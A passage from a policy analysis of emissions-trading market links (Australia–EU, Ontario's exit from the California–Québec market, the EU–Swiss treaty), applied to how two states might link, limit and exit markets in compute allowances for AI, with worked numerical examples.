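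The market's good early results did not protect it either. The Australian Treasury's *Clean Energy Future Package working in Australia's interest* (2013) reported that emissions from the main electricity grid had fallen by 7.7 per cent in the first nine months, and that heavily exposed exporters paid an effective price of only A$1.30 a tonne. The fall had other causes as well, such as renewable energy subsidies and lower demand, but the figures were about as good as the government could have hoped for from a market less than a year old.

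The low European price made Australia's carbon market harder to defend. According to RenewEconomy's *Australia's 'carbon budget black hole'*, the opposition presented the election as a referendum on the carbon tax and stressed the missing revenue. It could attack the carbon price both for costing households too much and for raising too little. The fall in price also left supporters with a weaker scheme to defend. A May 2013 Crikey article argued that the EU link would weaken the scheme so much that keeping it would be "scarcely better than its demise", though the article did not favour repeal and called the opposition's alternative shameful.

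But New Zealand's market survived a similar fall in price. It was linked to the Kyoto market, and its firms surrendered cheap Kyoto credits while saving their domestic allowances for later. *Evolution of the New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme* records that the country cut this link in mid-2015 and kept its market. A low price imported through a link may badly weaken a carbon market, but New Zealand's case suggests that only a government opposed to the market will abolish it.

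The lack of a treaty probably mattered least. EU governments authorised formal talks only on 13 May 2013, less than four months before the Australian election. In July the European Commission sued them over how closely they could direct its negotiators. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in *European Commission v Council of the European Union* (2015), a year after the repeal. To have a treaty by September 2013, the two sides would have had to negotiate far faster than the EU and Switzerland did.

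Even a treaty might not have saved the market. The Australian parliament can repeal a domestic law that implements a treaty, and the EU itself sought terms on ending the link in its directives. A two-way link could have created a group of European firms that held Australian permits and would lose money on repeal, but the one-way plan did not. Australian firms that had bought EU allowances in advance, as Combet invited them to on the day of the announcement, could still sell them in Europe.

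The link probably did not cause the repeal, since the party that carried out the repeal had promised it before the link and showed no interest in a lower carbon price. But the link did tie the market's reputation to a European slump during an election year. It also gave the opposition a new complaint, that the government was handing control of Australian electricity prices to Europe.

### Who has to trust whom in a one-way compute link

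Suppose that state A accepts compute allowances from state B, but B does not accept A's. Only A then needs to trust the other state's measurements. If firms in B hide some of the computation they run and sell the allowances that should have covered it to firms in A, total computation rises. Firms in A cannot do the same, because their allowances cannot enter B's market.

A one-way link therefore suits two states when the seller has the better record of measurement. In 2012 Europe had seven years of experience and Australia had two months, so the plan rightly made Europe the seller. Two new compute systems might not be able to choose the seller on this basis, because allowances flow only towards the higher price. If allowances cost more in A and A had the more reliable inspectors, B could safely accept A's allowances, but no one in B would have a reason to buy them.

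The one-way stage also doesn't show B whether A measures well, because B's inspectors would learn that from A's reports and audits, which they could study without any link. Staging does let the two regulators try out transfers while mistakes in A's measurements can't spread to B. If B's government distrusts A, it would also find matching units easier to accept than a direct connection between registries, because A's regulator needs only an ordinary account in B.

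### Controls to keep until the link works

The Australian case suggests that a state should keep its floor price during the one-way stage. Suppose A and B have opened the one-way link at a joint price of 50, and demand in B then falls by 30 units at every price. The table assumes that A auctions all its allowances and that firms cannot bank any.

| After the fall in B's demand | Price in A | Used in A | Used in both | A's revenue |
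|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 80 | 60 | 80 | 4,800 |
| One-way link, no floor | 20 | 90 | 100 | 1,200 |
| One-way link, floor of 40 in A | 40 | 80 | 100 | 3,200 |

Without a link, B's firms would leave 20 of their 40 allowances unused. The link lets firms in A buy the surplus, so a slump in B leads to more computation in A. The price in A is 20 instead of the 80 it would be without a link, although demand in A has not changed.

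A price floor of 40, enforced by a surrender fee like the one Australia had planned, would not affect trade at the normal price of 50. After the slump, B's allowances would be almost worthless, and A would charge nearly 40 on each import. A's firms would import 20 units instead of 30, and A's revenue would be 3,200 instead of 1,200. The floor doesn't reduce total computation here, because B's firms use the allowances they cannot sell. A state that relied on the link for safety would also need a limit on imports.

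A one-way link already treats A's and B's allowances differently, so B would have less reason to object that the fee makes its allowances worth less than A's. That objection would be fair in a two-way link based on mutual recognition. A could promise to end the fee on the day B starts to accept A's allowances. Similarly, Britain will drop its minimum auction price only when its link with the EU starts.

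A should also avoid promising a fixed sum from allowance revenue before it knows the linked price. Australia had committed nearly A$5 billion a year to household compensation, and that amount did not shrink when the expected carbon price fell. Plan A's Citizen's Dividend would avoid this shortfall if payments rose and fell with revenue, but voters would then see the price fall in their own payments. In the example, the total dividend funded by A's auctions would shrink from 4,800 to 3,000 when the link opened, even without a slump in B. The government could explain this in advance or use some of the firms' gains to make up the difference.

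### How long to run a market first

California and Québec linked their markets after one or two years, and the link has lasted more than a decade. Australia originally planned to wait three years. How long a market runs before linking is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last.

Political support is a better test of when to commit to a link. When Australia announced its link, the main opposition party had already promised to abolish the country's carbon market, and an election was due within about a year. Waiting for the election would have done little harm, because the first stage of the link was not due to begin until 22 months after the vote. Officials could have compared monitoring rules and designed the registries in the meantime. Announcing a date and changing the law did the damage, because from then on the government had to use European prices in its forecasts.

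Two states with compute markets could apply the same test. Each would first complete at least one full cycle of reporting, verification and allowance surrender, and hold one national election in which a party with a chance of winning could have promised repeal. If both markets survived, the governments would then set a date for the link. A change of government that left a market in place would be stronger evidence of its durability than the re-election of the party that created it.

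Waiting would do more harm with compute than it would have with carbon. If caps quadrupled every year, as Plan A's limit allows, a market would issue 64 times as many allowances after three years as it did at the start. The partners would then be linking much larger markets than the ones they had tested, with newer chips and perhaps different leading developers. They might have to accept a shorter trial and keep more controls during the one-way stage.

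A state without competitive elections could not pass the electoral test. Its partner might instead check whether the regulator had ever enforced the cap against a developer the government favoured.

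## Limiting how much compute can move between states

Two states whose markets had lasted, and whose inspectors trusted each other, could still disagree about where the computing should happen. A compute allowance sold across a border lets the buyer's state train or run more AI and the seller's state less. In the two-state example, linking raises A's share of the capped computation from 60 to 75 per cent, so A goes from doing one and a half times as much computing as B to three times as much. The economic case for linking ignored this shift because it assumed that location does not matter. *Linking Carbon Markets with Different Initial Conditions*, by Woerman, Burtraw and colleagues, starts from that assumption for greenhouse gases.

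### A market in which place mattered

Where emissions are cut matters a little even for carbon, because a power station that burns less coal also pollutes the local air less. *Transitional Restricted Linkage Between Emissions Trading Schemes* (Quemin and de Perthuis, 2018) lists losing such side benefits as one reason a government might limit imports of allowances. Location matters much more for smog, for which Los Angeles has run an allowance market since 1994.

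An early design for RECLAIM, as that market is known, divided the region into 38 zones with no trade between them, which would have eliminated most of the savings. The planners also considered a single market with a different trading ratio for each pair of places, but the ratios were too hard to calculate. They settled on two zones. Sources near the coast add more to ozone because the wind carries their pollution inland, so allowances could move from the coast to the inland zone but not back. Quemin and de Perthuis report that the market met its targets without creating local hot spots.

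Two rival states could not copy this rule. It relied on everyone in Los Angeles agreeing which way the wind blew, whereas each state's government would regard computation in the other state as more dangerous. Whichever direction of trade they allowed, one government would think it was the wrong one.

### Why a rival might refuse to sell

Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm", and for rival states much of the harm depends on who uses the compute. B might fear that A will use the extra 15 units to find weaknesses in B's computer networks, design weapons or speed up its own AI research. B's firms sell because the price of 50 is more than an allowance is worth to them, and they don't account for what B loses as a state when A pulls ahead.

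That loss can outweigh the gain from trade even if it is small. Linking increases A's lead (its computation minus B's) from 20 units to 50. If B's government values the harm from each extra unit of lead at 15 (an invented figure), B's security loss from linking is 450 and its gain from trade is 225.

The payment of 750 can't easily repair the damage. Under a fixed cap, B can use the money to regain computation only by outbidding A's firms for the allowances its own firms have just sold. A lead may also grow by itself if better models help to build their successors, and a trained model remains useful long after its developer has surrendered the allowances. Worse, a government determined to win could subsidise its companies' purchases. If the two states adopted caps to avoid a race, the link would let them race anyway by bidding against each other for allowances.

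Defenders of trade can answer that B's firms sell willingly and that B's government agreed to the link, but this answer works only if B's government has a say in how many allowances leave the country. If A values its lead as much as B fears it, some price would make both states better off, but firms would set the market price without regard to A's lead.

If A and B are allies, B may not mind A's lead. If both worry about a third country, moving computation to wherever it is worth most could make the pair stronger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public–private project. Governments prepared to do that would have little reason to worry about how many data centres the others have.

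A could also give B access to the models it trains with B's allowances. The value of this depends on the form of access. If B's users reach the model through A's servers, A can cut them off. A can't withdraw a copy of the model once B has it, but B needs computation to run the copy, and if the caps cover inference, B has only 25 units instead of 40. A might promise to use 15 units a year to answer B's users, which would restore B's share of the use but not its control over the machines.

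### A limit on the number of allowances

*Options and Issues for Restricted Linking of Emissions Trading Systems* (Lazarus, Schneider and colleagues, 2015) compares quotas, one-way links, exchange rates and discounts as ways to restrict a link between carbon markets. It judges them by their environmental and economic benefits, political feasibility and practicality. Governments have used quotas mainly to limit credits from emission-cutting projects. According to Quemin and de Perthuis, a firm can generally use these credits to cover no more than 15 per cent of its obligation.

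Suppose B lets only 5 allowances a year go to A. Firms in A then use 65 units and firms in B use 35, so A's share rises to 65 per cent instead of 75. The first unit to move is worth 60 more in A than in B, and each further unit narrows the gap by 4. The five together produce a gain of 250, more than half the 450 from an open link, although only a third as many allowances move. In general, a limit that allows a fraction $\alpha$ of the unrestricted flow keeps this share of the gain:

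$$\alpha(2 - \alpha)$$

Allowing a tenth of the flow keeps 19 per cent of the gain, and allowing half keeps 75 per cent. The formula comes from Quemin and de Perthuis's model, which also uses straight-line demand curves.

Under the limit, the price is 70 in A and 30 in B. Somebody collects the difference of 40 on each of the five allowances traded, or 200 in all. Quemin and de Perthuis find that the split of this money depends on bargaining and is hard to predict, but they suggest that governments could auction licences and require one for each foreign allowance. If B auctions five export licences, firms will pay up to 40 for each. B then gains 225, the same as under an open link, while A's gain falls from 225 to 25. If A auctions import licences instead, A keeps its 225 and B gets 25.

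So the state that sells the licences can restrict trade this tightly without losing anything, and it could even profit from a looser limit. With a limit of 10 allowances, it would gain 300. Its partner should therefore be suspicious of any limit justified by national security. Quemin and de Perthuis show that two states never both prefer the same limit to an open link, at least when they consider only the gains from trade.

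B can enforce an export limit on its own. Burtraw, Palmer and colleagues (2013), in *Linking by Degrees*, point out that an exporting regulator can restrict access to its registry, or withdraw and reissue allowances that nobody has used within a set time. A quota also protects against surges of cheap imports. In the earlier example of a slump in B, a one-way link let A's firms buy 30 surplus allowances and kept total computation at 100 units. With a quota of 5, A would use 65 units and B 20, for a total of 85.

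A limit also weakens B's incentive to issue extra allowances for export. Quemin and de Perthuis cite two earlier models in which importing countries restrict trade for this reason. In the example, B can gain at most 75 by raising its cap under an open link. Under a limit of 5 with auctioned export licences, it can gain at most 25, because its own firms would have to use the additional allowances.

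The limit should apply to net flows, since firms in the Swiss and EU markets send each other large numbers of allowances that nearly cancel out. Banking, or saving allowances for later years, is a harder problem. If A's firms imported 5 allowances in each of three years and used only 60 units in the first two, they could use 75 in the third, and the limit would have achieved nothing for that year. Rivals would therefore need to cap the computation done in each state each year, as well as the allowances moved.

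Governments could instead tax allowances at the border, much as China once taxed the export of credits from Kyoto Protocol projects. A tax of 40 per allowance would also limit trade to 5 allowances, and it would raise 200. Quemin and de Perthuis prefer a tax in some respects, because it makes clear who receives the money and links the two prices. But if A's demand rose by 30 units at every price, 20 allowances would move despite the tax, compared with 5 under the quota. B's government would collect more revenue, but B would fall further behind A in compute.

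### Exchange rates and discounts

An exchange rate sets no limit on how many allowances move. Suppose a firm in A must surrender two of B's allowances for each extra unit of computation. If $m$ allowances leave B, A's firms can use $m/2$ more units. The price in A falls to $80 - m$ and the price in B rises to $20 + 2m$. Trade continues until two of B's allowances cost as much as one of A's:

$$80 - m = 2(20 + 2m), \qquad m = 8$$

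B gives up 8 units and A gains 4, so A uses 64 units, B uses 32 and total computation falls from 100 to 96. The gain from trade is only 80. However, if each unit does 80 in harm to A and 20 to B, as their original caps imply, the 4 unused units save the two states another 400. The combined benefit of 480 slightly exceeds the 450 from an open link, so two states worried about total computation might well prefer the exchange rate.

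It is less useful to a state worried about its share. A ends up with two-thirds of the computation, more than the 65 per cent it has under the limit of 5, because B gives up two units for every one that A gains.

The total falls only if the rate is within a certain range, which in the example is between one and four. At four, a firm in A would have to pay 80 for enough of B's allowances to cover one unit, so trade stops. Above four, trade reverses and the total rises. To reduce the total the most, Quemin and de Perthuis recommend setting the rate at the square root of the ratio between the separate prices. With prices of 80 and 20, that rate is two. A rate of about 1.8 would reduce the total slightly more here because the example's demand curves have equal slopes.

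Once a link opens, regulators can no longer observe those separate prices, and a change in demand can turn a good rate into a bad one. At two to one, each of A's allowances covers two units in B. Suppose demand in B rises by 15 units at every price, raising its separate price from 20 to 50. A's allowances would still cost more, at 80, but a firm in B would now pay up to 100 for one. Two allowances would move to B, where they would cover 4 units, and total computation would rise to 102. If demand shifted enough to swap the two starting prices, 14 allowances would leave A and cover 28 units in B, for a total of 114.

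Burtraw and colleagues found the same reversal when they modelled a link between the power sectors in California's market and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power stations in the northeastern United States. In the model, 2020 allowances cost $14.20 in California and $7.20 in the northeast before the markets were linked. The team then required three northeastern allowances for each tonne emitted in California, as a rough adjustment for the northeast's looser cap. This rate was too high, because Californian allowances cost only about twice as much, and it made California the seller. Combined emissions rose from 17 per cent below the baseline to 14 per cent below it.

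A discount avoids this, because each state can mark down the other's allowances. If A and B both require two foreign allowances per unit, total computation falls whichever way trade goes. If B's separate price rises to 50, firms in neither state would gain by buying foreign allowances, so the total would stay at 100. *Options for Restricted Linking* (Lazarus, Schneider and colleagues, 2015) notes a drawback: discounted allowances are less interchangeable, which makes the combined market less liquid.

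Schneider, Lazarus and colleagues (2017) examined quotas, exchange rates and discounts in *Restricted linking of emissions trading systems*. According to a summary by their institute, SEI, they favoured quotas as a step towards full linking and discounts as a way to cut emissions further, and found exchange rates the most troublesome because a badly set rate can raise both emissions and costs. When Quemin and de Perthuis wrote in 2018, nobody had tried an exchange rate between carbon markets.

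### A pair of allies and a pair of rivals

The table compares the options for two pairs of states with identical markets. In the first pair, B does not mind A's lead. In the second, B loses 15 for each unit by which A's lead grows, as before. The gains exclude any harm avoided by reducing the total.

| | Used in A | Used in B | A's share | Total gain from trade | B's gain, allies | B's gain, rivals |
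|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate markets | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open link | 75 | 25 | 75% | 450 | 225 | −225 |
| Limit of 5, B sells licences | 65 | 35 | 65% | 250 | 225 | 75 |
| Limit of 5, A sells licences | 65 | 35 | 65% | 250 | 25 | −125 |
| Two B allowances per unit | 64 | 32 | 67% | 80 | 64 | −116 |

The allies should open the link fully, or use a limit for a few years while they learn how it works. Lazarus and colleagues describe quotas as a way to "test the waters". If the allies also want less total computation, they should lower a cap and trade one for one instead of using an exchange rate. Quemin and de Perthuis prove a general version of this result. In the example, cutting B's cap from 40 to 36 gives the same total as the exchange rate, 96, but A gains 169 from trade instead of 16, and B gains 73 instead of 64.

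That advice would be bad for the rivals, because it would give A 76 per cent of the computation. B's only profitable option in the table is an export limit with licences that B sells itself. A limit of five is also best for B if the cost of A's lead is 15 per unit. If the cost is 30 or more, B should not sell any allowances. If B is a rival, the exchange rate leaves it worse off, even counting the 80 in harm it avoids when total computation falls by 4 units.

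A would still gain under B's preferred limit, but only 25 a year, which might not pay for a joint registry and inspectors. It would gain more if it also valued its lead. Rivals might therefore find a link either too dangerous or hardly worth having. Their governments could instead negotiate each transfer, as treasuries did with national quotas under the Kyoto Protocol, and set a price that compensated B for its loss of position.

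Pairs of states will not fit neatly into one group. An ally may become a competitor under its next government, and two friendly states may have AI companies that compete for the same customers. An annual limit helps because the partners can raise it as trust grows, without deciding in advance how high it will eventually go.

### Renting computers across the border

All these restrictions apply to allowances, but a company in A can rent chips in B over the internet and get more computation without importing any allowances. If each state requires allowances only for computation done on its own territory, the data centre in B surrenders B's allowances, and A's regulator has nothing to check.

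Under the limit of 5, an allowance costs 70 in A and 30 in B, so a developer in A saves up to 40 on every unit of work it moves to a rented machine in B. If chips in B are just as good and cost the same apart from the allowance, companies from A will keep renting until the two prices meet at 50. They then use 75 units and companies from B use 25, the same as under an open link. If firms stopped importing allowances, the official figures would still show 60 units in A and 40 in B.

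The same thing could happen without an agreement to link, because free trade in cloud services would connect the two states' separate compute markets. B's cloud companies would profit by renting to A's developers, and B's own start-ups would face higher prices. Refusing to recognise A's allowances would not protect B's share of computation unless B also controlled who could rent its machines.

An AI developer can use another state's compute allowances without importing them by sending its data there over a cable and getting back a trained model. This is harder for steelmakers. A German firm that wants to use Swiss emissions permits without importing them has to build a furnace in Switzerland and ship the steel home.

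Remote work has drawbacks. Moving large amounts of data takes time, and a developer may not want to store a valuable model in a country that might copy it. Fear of theft would probably deter developers from doing their most important training runs in a rival country more than in an allied one. But a developer could send ordinary work to B and keep its own machines for the sensitive runs, which would free just as many allowances at home.

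### Where the chips stand or where the developer is based

Belfield's account of domestic regulation covers both systems trained on a state's territory and systems trained by companies headquartered there. The American rules he described in 2024 used a third test, requiring reports on large foreign cloud computing jobs in data centres owned by American companies. The choice of test determines whose allowances a rented machine uses up.

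If A's developers owe A's allowances wherever they compute, renting in B no longer helps them. With a limit of 5, they can use 65 units in total across both states. But A's regulator would have to measure work inside B's data centres, and developers could avoid the rule by moving their headquarters to B. A company using 10 units a year would save about 400 by doing so, because allowances cost 30 in B instead of 70. It might not have to move if a subsidiary in B could sign the rental contract.

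For two allies, the simpler rule based on where the chips are is probably enough. They would still want to know about large foreign customers, but they wouldn't mind if a developer from A used some of B's allowances.

Rivals could keep the same rule for surrender and count cross-border rentals against the transfer limit. If companies from A had already rented 3 units in B that year, B would let only 2 more allowances leave. B's cloud companies would have to identify the people behind each large contract, including the owners of any local subsidiary. B would have good reason to enforce this because it fears A's lead, and its police could reach the companies. Developers might also divide their work to stay below thresholds, as Christoph warns, so B would have to add up each customer's smaller jobs across all its cloud companies.

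A third country could undo this arrangement. If companies from A rented 10 units in state C, which has no cap, they would have 75 units, as many as under an open link, even though B limited exports to 5. World computation would rise by 10. B's inspectors have no power in C. A could require its own developers to report work done abroad and surrender allowances for it, but a government that wanted its companies to win might not check carefully. Belfield's proposal to make access to advanced chips conditional on certified regulation would put direct pressure on C, if the chip-making states agreed to use it that way.

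The right test may also depend on the kind of computation. When a developer from A serves customers from a rented data centre in B, B's government can shut the service down, so hosting the chips gives B some control. But if the developer trains a model there, it can copy the finished model to A and cancel the contract. Rivals should therefore count training computation towards the state whose developer keeps the model.

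## Leaving a link

A state that thinks transfer limits no longer protect it can stop accepting its partner's allowances. It can suspend the link temporarily, or terminate it with notice, which ends it permanently on a date firms know in advance. It can also leave without the notice its partners expected, as Ontario did in 2018, six months after linking its carbon market to California's and Québec's. Firms holding foreign allowances may fare very differently in each case, and the treatment they expect can move prices long before a state leaves.

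### Suspension and termination in the Swiss treaty

The *Agreement between the European Union and the Swiss Confederation* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) covers suspension and termination in separate articles. Either side may suspend recognition of the other's allowances if it considers that the other has broken a main obligation, such as meeting the essential criteria, keeping its registry secure or giving notice of new laws. It may also do so if the other announces a plan to link with a third country or leave the treaty.

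A side that alleges a breach can suspend the link without proving it first. It sends a written justification and publishes its decision at once. The suspension lasts until the two sides settle the dispute, which can take six months in the Joint Committee and longer if it goes to arbitration. In the other two cases the suspension lasts three months, but the side that imposed it may shorten or extend it. Neither side can later suspend the link because of a new law if neither asked in time to discuss that law in the Joint Committee, or if the committee found that it did not directly affect the essential criteria.

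During a suspension, firms cannot surrender foreign allowances, but they can still trade them. A Swiss cement plant with 1,000 EU allowances could sell them to a German firm and buy Swiss ones instead. It would lose money only if Swiss allowances cost more than EU ones.

Either side may terminate the treaty at any time and for any reason, after consulting the other in the Joint Committee. Termination takes effect six months after notice. If one side abolishes its carbon market, as Australia did, the treaty ends automatically on that market's last day, even if firms have had little warning.

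The six-month notice period offers less protection than it seems to, because notice of termination is a ground for suspension. The side that receives notice can stop accepting the other's allowances the same day and extend the suspension until the treaty ends. Even without a suspension, the treaty could end shortly before a surrender deadline. If Switzerland gave notice on 1 March, the treaty would end on 1 September, four weeks before the EU's deadline. A German firm that had planned to use Swiss allowances would have to surrender them early or sell them.

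The 2017 text does not specify what happens to foreign allowances that firms still hold when the treaty ends. The duty to recognise them ends too, so presumably they would count only in the system that issued them. Under the treaty, if the two sides cannot agree on further use of the information they have shared, either can demand that the other delete it, apart from registry data. Deletion would give little protection in a compute link, because officials who had read a report on a rival's data centres would remember what was in it.

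### What "shall endeavour" was worth

The 2017 agreement between California, Québec and Ontario sets a longer notice period, 12 months, but a party that intends to withdraw only has to try to meet it ("shall endeavour", in the text published by the California Air Resources Board). The party must also try to leave at the end of a compliance period, the cycle of several years after which firms settle their obligations. For Ontario, that would have meant 31 December 2020.

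*Examining Ontario's Departure from the Western Climate Initiative* (Papy, 2024) concludes that this wording does not make the dates binding. The preamble also preserves each party's right to repeal its own rules. A party needs only to give written notice to leave, but ending the agreement for everyone takes the written consent of all the parties and a further 12 months. The agreement has no suspension clause.

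Papy finds from some traders' later legal claims that they knew Ontario might abolish its market, but assumed it would leave in December 2020 or at least give a year's notice. The agreement seems to have given them a false sense of security.

### Ontario's exit in 2018

Ontario opened its carbon market in January 2017, joined the link on 1 January 2018, and took part in joint auctions that February and May. CARB's *California, Quebec & Ontario release results for second joint cap-and-trade auction* reports that the May auction sold all 90.6 million allowances that firms could use immediately, at US$14.65 each. Fewer than half of the 12.4 million allowances dated 2021 sold. According to EDF's *Second California-Quebec-Ontario carbon auction sells out, showing market's strength*, uncertainty about Ontario was the likely reason for the weaker demand for future allowances. An election was due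 there in June, and the Conservatives, led by Doug Ford, had promised to abolish the market.

Ford won on 7 June. On 15 June, two weeks before taking office, he announced that Ontario would leave the link and stop taking part in joint auctions. That day was Ontario's deadline for telling its partners whether it would join the August auction. Under the agreement, each party should inform the others before such announcements, but California and Québec apparently had no warning.

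By the end of that day, California and Québec had blocked transfers between Ontario's accounts and their own. Ontario's firms could still trade with one another, but could no longer sell allowances to buyers in California or Québec. Without the block, the firms would have had a strong incentive to sell as many as possible there, because their allowances might soon be worthless.

Ford's government took office on 29 June. On 3 July, 18 days after the announcement, it repealed the carbon market regulation and banned trading in allowances. California and Québec held the August auction without Ontario, as *Enforcement and Withdrawal* records.

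On 25 July the government introduced a bill to wind up the market. Firms had to surrender allowances for their emissions up to 3 July and could claim compensation for surplus allowances they had bought. Traders with no emissions to cover would get nothing. The environment minister's reason was that they "chose to take risks as market traders and speculators". The bill also barred claims against the government.

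That did not prevent litigation. Greenpeace sued, and most of the judges on an Ontario court found that the government had acted unlawfully by ending the market without public consultation. They dismissed the case because the government had since held a consultation and passed the law. Koch Industries, an American company whose trading arm had bought Ontario allowances, sought about US$30 million from Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement. Koch argued that Ontario had taken its property, and Canada replied that an allowance is only a revocable permission to emit. An arbitration tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 for lack of jurisdiction.

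### The allowances Ontario left behind

The block on transfers came too late to affect allowances that firms in California and Québec had already bought. According to Québec's environment ministry (2019), accounts in California and Québec held 13,186,967 more allowances and credits on 3 July 2018 than the two governments had issued. This figure is net of Californian and Québec allowances left in Ontario. The excess was about 1 per cent of the allowances that firms in California and Québec held, and was worth roughly US$193 million at the May auction price.

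Ontario's firms did not have to surrender allowances for emissions after 3 July. If California and Québec had accepted the imported allowances, their firms could have emitted more without anyone in Ontario having to emit less.

California and Quebec let firms keep and use the allowances, but reduced their own supply. Carbon Pulse's *California, Quebec retire CO2 allowances for Ontario de-linkage as WCI surplus builds* reported in July 2019 that regulators had retired allowances to account for Ontario's exit. ICAP's *Californian officials approve cap-and-trade amendments paving way until 2030* explains that California's December 2018 rule changes allow officials to withhold future allowances to offset a net surplus from a departing partner. CARB noted that the same amendments ended California's acceptance of Ontario's market, five months after Ontario had closed it.

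This protected firms and kept the joint cap roughly intact, but at the expense of California and Québec, which gave up allowances they could presumably have sold. The agreement did not oblige Ontario to return any of the money it had earned from selling its own allowances.

A compute link between two states of similar size would be harder to repair. Suppose B repeals its cap just after A's firms have imported 15 allowances. A's firms use 75 units, while B's firms, which no longer need allowances, use 50. Total computation reaches 125 instead of 100. A could issue 15 fewer allowances the following year, but this would not limit computation in B.

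### Marking allowances before an exit

After Britain voted to leave the EU, officials feared that a sudden exit might free British firms from having to surrender allowances, and that those firms would sell theirs to firms in other member states. In early 2018 the EU therefore adopted a rule requiring a country code on allowances Britain issued from that year on. No firm could surrender the marked allowances if EU law ceased to apply in Britain before British firms had to cover their emissions.

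Britain brought its surrender deadline for 2018 emissions forward to March 2019, just before it was due to leave the EU. This reduced the risk that its firms would escape their obligations. It later agreed to stay in the EU's carbon market until the end of 2020.

Marking allowances by issuer lets a regulator refuse a departing partner's allowances while still accepting everyone else's. If marking begins with newly issued allowances, it also protects firms that bought earlier, before they had reason to expect trouble. The Swiss treaty requires every allowance to be marked from the start. In the market that Ontario left, firms could not tell which government had issued an allowance, so cancelling Ontario's allowances in accounts outside the province would have been unfair.

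But once buyers can tell allowances apart, they may stop paying the same price for both kinds.

### How an expected exit moves prices

Pizer and Yates (2015), in *Terminating links between emission trading programs*, model two carbon markets that are linked in one period and separate in the next. Firms can bank allowances from the first period and know in advance how regulators will treat those allowances. Under what Pizer and Yates call asymmetric delinking, a banked allowance counts only in the system that issued it. Under symmetric delinking, its origin doesn't matter. Regulators either split every banked allowance in the same proportion between the two systems or let the holder choose which system to use it in.

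The two-state compute example shows why this affects prices before the link ends. An allowance is worth 50 if the link lasts. If it ends, A's allowances are worth 80 and B's 20. Let $\phi$ be the chance of an exit, as firms see it. If banked allowances return to their origin, a firm saving one for next year should be willing to pay about

$$P_A = 80\phi + 50(1-\phi), \qquad P_B = 20\phi + 50(1-\phi)$$

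With $\phi$ at 40 per cent, that is 62 for one of A's and 38 for one of B's, although either covers the same computation today. If half of every banked allowance would count in each state, both would be worth 50. If holders could choose, they would use the allowances in A, and both would be worth 62. (These sums ignore interest and the effect of the saved allowances on later prices, which Pizer and Yates's model includes.)

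Firms that expect asymmetric treatment save the allowances that will become scarce and surrender the others first. Pizer and Yates illustrate this with an EU–Australia link that opens as planned and then ends after 2019. The linked price is $15. Under asymmetric delinking, Australian allowances cost $24.53 in 2019 and EU allowances cost $11.67, even though firms can still use either. Firms save all of Australia's 2019 allowances and use EU allowances to cover their emissions in both Australia and the EU.

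Cutting emissions costs about $3.6 billion more than it would if the systems stayed linked. If four-fifths of the banked allowances count in Australia instead, the price stays at $15 in both systems and there is no extra cost. But if all of them count in the EU, the extra cost is nearly twice as high as under asymmetric delinking.

A false rumour that the link will end also raises costs, by $224 million if firms expect asymmetric treatment and are certain the rumour is true. If the link ends when nobody expected it to, the extra cost is about $5.4 billion, compared with $3.6 billion when firms are warned. In this example, warning firms saves about $1.9 billion because it gives them time to set aside the allowances they will need.

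New Jersey's exit from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative in 2011 followed the more generous pattern. The state announced in May that it would leave at the end of the year. Almost immediately, the remaining states promised to accept the New Jersey allowances already in circulation for 2011 and earlier years, and they later extended the promise to future allowances. Pizer and Yates suspect that traders would otherwise have assumed the allowances would not be accepted. They advise governments to decide when they create a link how allowances will be treated if it ends, though they acknowledge that planning for an exit might make one seem more likely.

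Pizer and Yates also point out that governments that want to separate care about more than cost. B might want to end a compute link because A has too much of the computation, and letting holders choose would send still more of it to A. They sketch another design that fits this case better. Each government would issue a limited number of rights to carry allowances into its market after the exit, and any saved allowance without such a right would become worthless. A and B could agree on how many rights to issue without treating one state's allowances as worse than the other's.

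### Twelve leftover allowances

Suppose firms in A bought 12 of B's compute allowances at 50 each and saved them after a year of weak demand. The link then ends, and the states keep their caps of 60 and 40. If nobody used the 12 saved allowances, the price would return to 80 in A and 20 in B.

A could honour the 12 allowances, cancel them or convert them into some number of its own allowances. The table assumes that in the first year after the exit, firms in A use whatever allowances remain valid.

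| A's treatment of the 12 | Used in A | Used in both | Price in A | Value of the holding | Holders' gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour them one for one | 72 | 112 | 56 | 672 | +72 |
| Convert them into 10 | 70 | 110 | 60 | 600 | 0 |
| Convert them into 3 | 63 | 103 | 74 | 222 | −378 |
| Honour them and issue 12 fewer | 60 | 100 | 80 | 960 | +360 |
| Cancel them | 60 | 100 | 80 | 0 | −600 |

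Honouring the saved allowances raises the year's total to 112, but only because firms left 12 unused the year before. Over the two years, firms use exactly as many allowances as the governments issued. Cancelling the saved allowances would cut that two-year total by 12, and their holders would bear the loss. Honouring them is therefore usually fair to everyone in a carbon market. A saved compute allowance, however, lets a firm do more than it could have done the year before, because algorithms have improved.

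Converting the 12 into 3 follows the ratio between the separate prices, 80 to 20, but the holders lose nearly two-thirds of what they paid. Converting the 12 into 10 returns exactly the 600 they paid.

If A followed California and Québec's approach, it would honour the 12 allowances and issue 12 fewer of its own. This would keep the year's total at 100, but A's government would auction only 48 allowances and earn 3,840 instead of 4,800, while the holders would make a profit of 360. A could prevent that profit by exchanging the 12 for 7.5 of its own allowances, worth 600 at the restored price, and issuing 7.5 fewer. The exchange looks like the fairest solution if A wants to protect both its cap and the firms that bought in good faith.

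If A refused the allowances and B still accepted them, the holders could try to sell them back. Selling all 12 at 20 each would bring in 240, but 12 allowances are nearly a third of B's annual cap. They would raise the supply in B to 52, and firms there want only 50 even when allowances are free. Unless firms saved some for later, the price in B would fall to zero.

### Notice and the rush to train

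These choices affect only the allowances that firms have not used. Suppose B has sold A 15 allowances a year for four years. If 12 remain when the link ends, A's firms have already used the other 48 to train or run models. B can keep all its future allowances at home, but it can't take back the models already trained, which A's developers can go on improving.

Long notice might make this worse. A developer in A that expects the price to rise from 50 to 80 has a reason to train now instead of next year, while one in B that expects it to fall to 20 has a reason to wait. The table shows what could happen if the link ended after one more year and firms could move work freely between the two years but could not bank allowances.

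| | A, notice year | B, notice year | A, next year | B, next year | A, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work moves | 75 | 25 | 60 | 40 | 135 |
| Firms in A bring work forward | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 140 |
| Firms in B also postpone work | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 150 |

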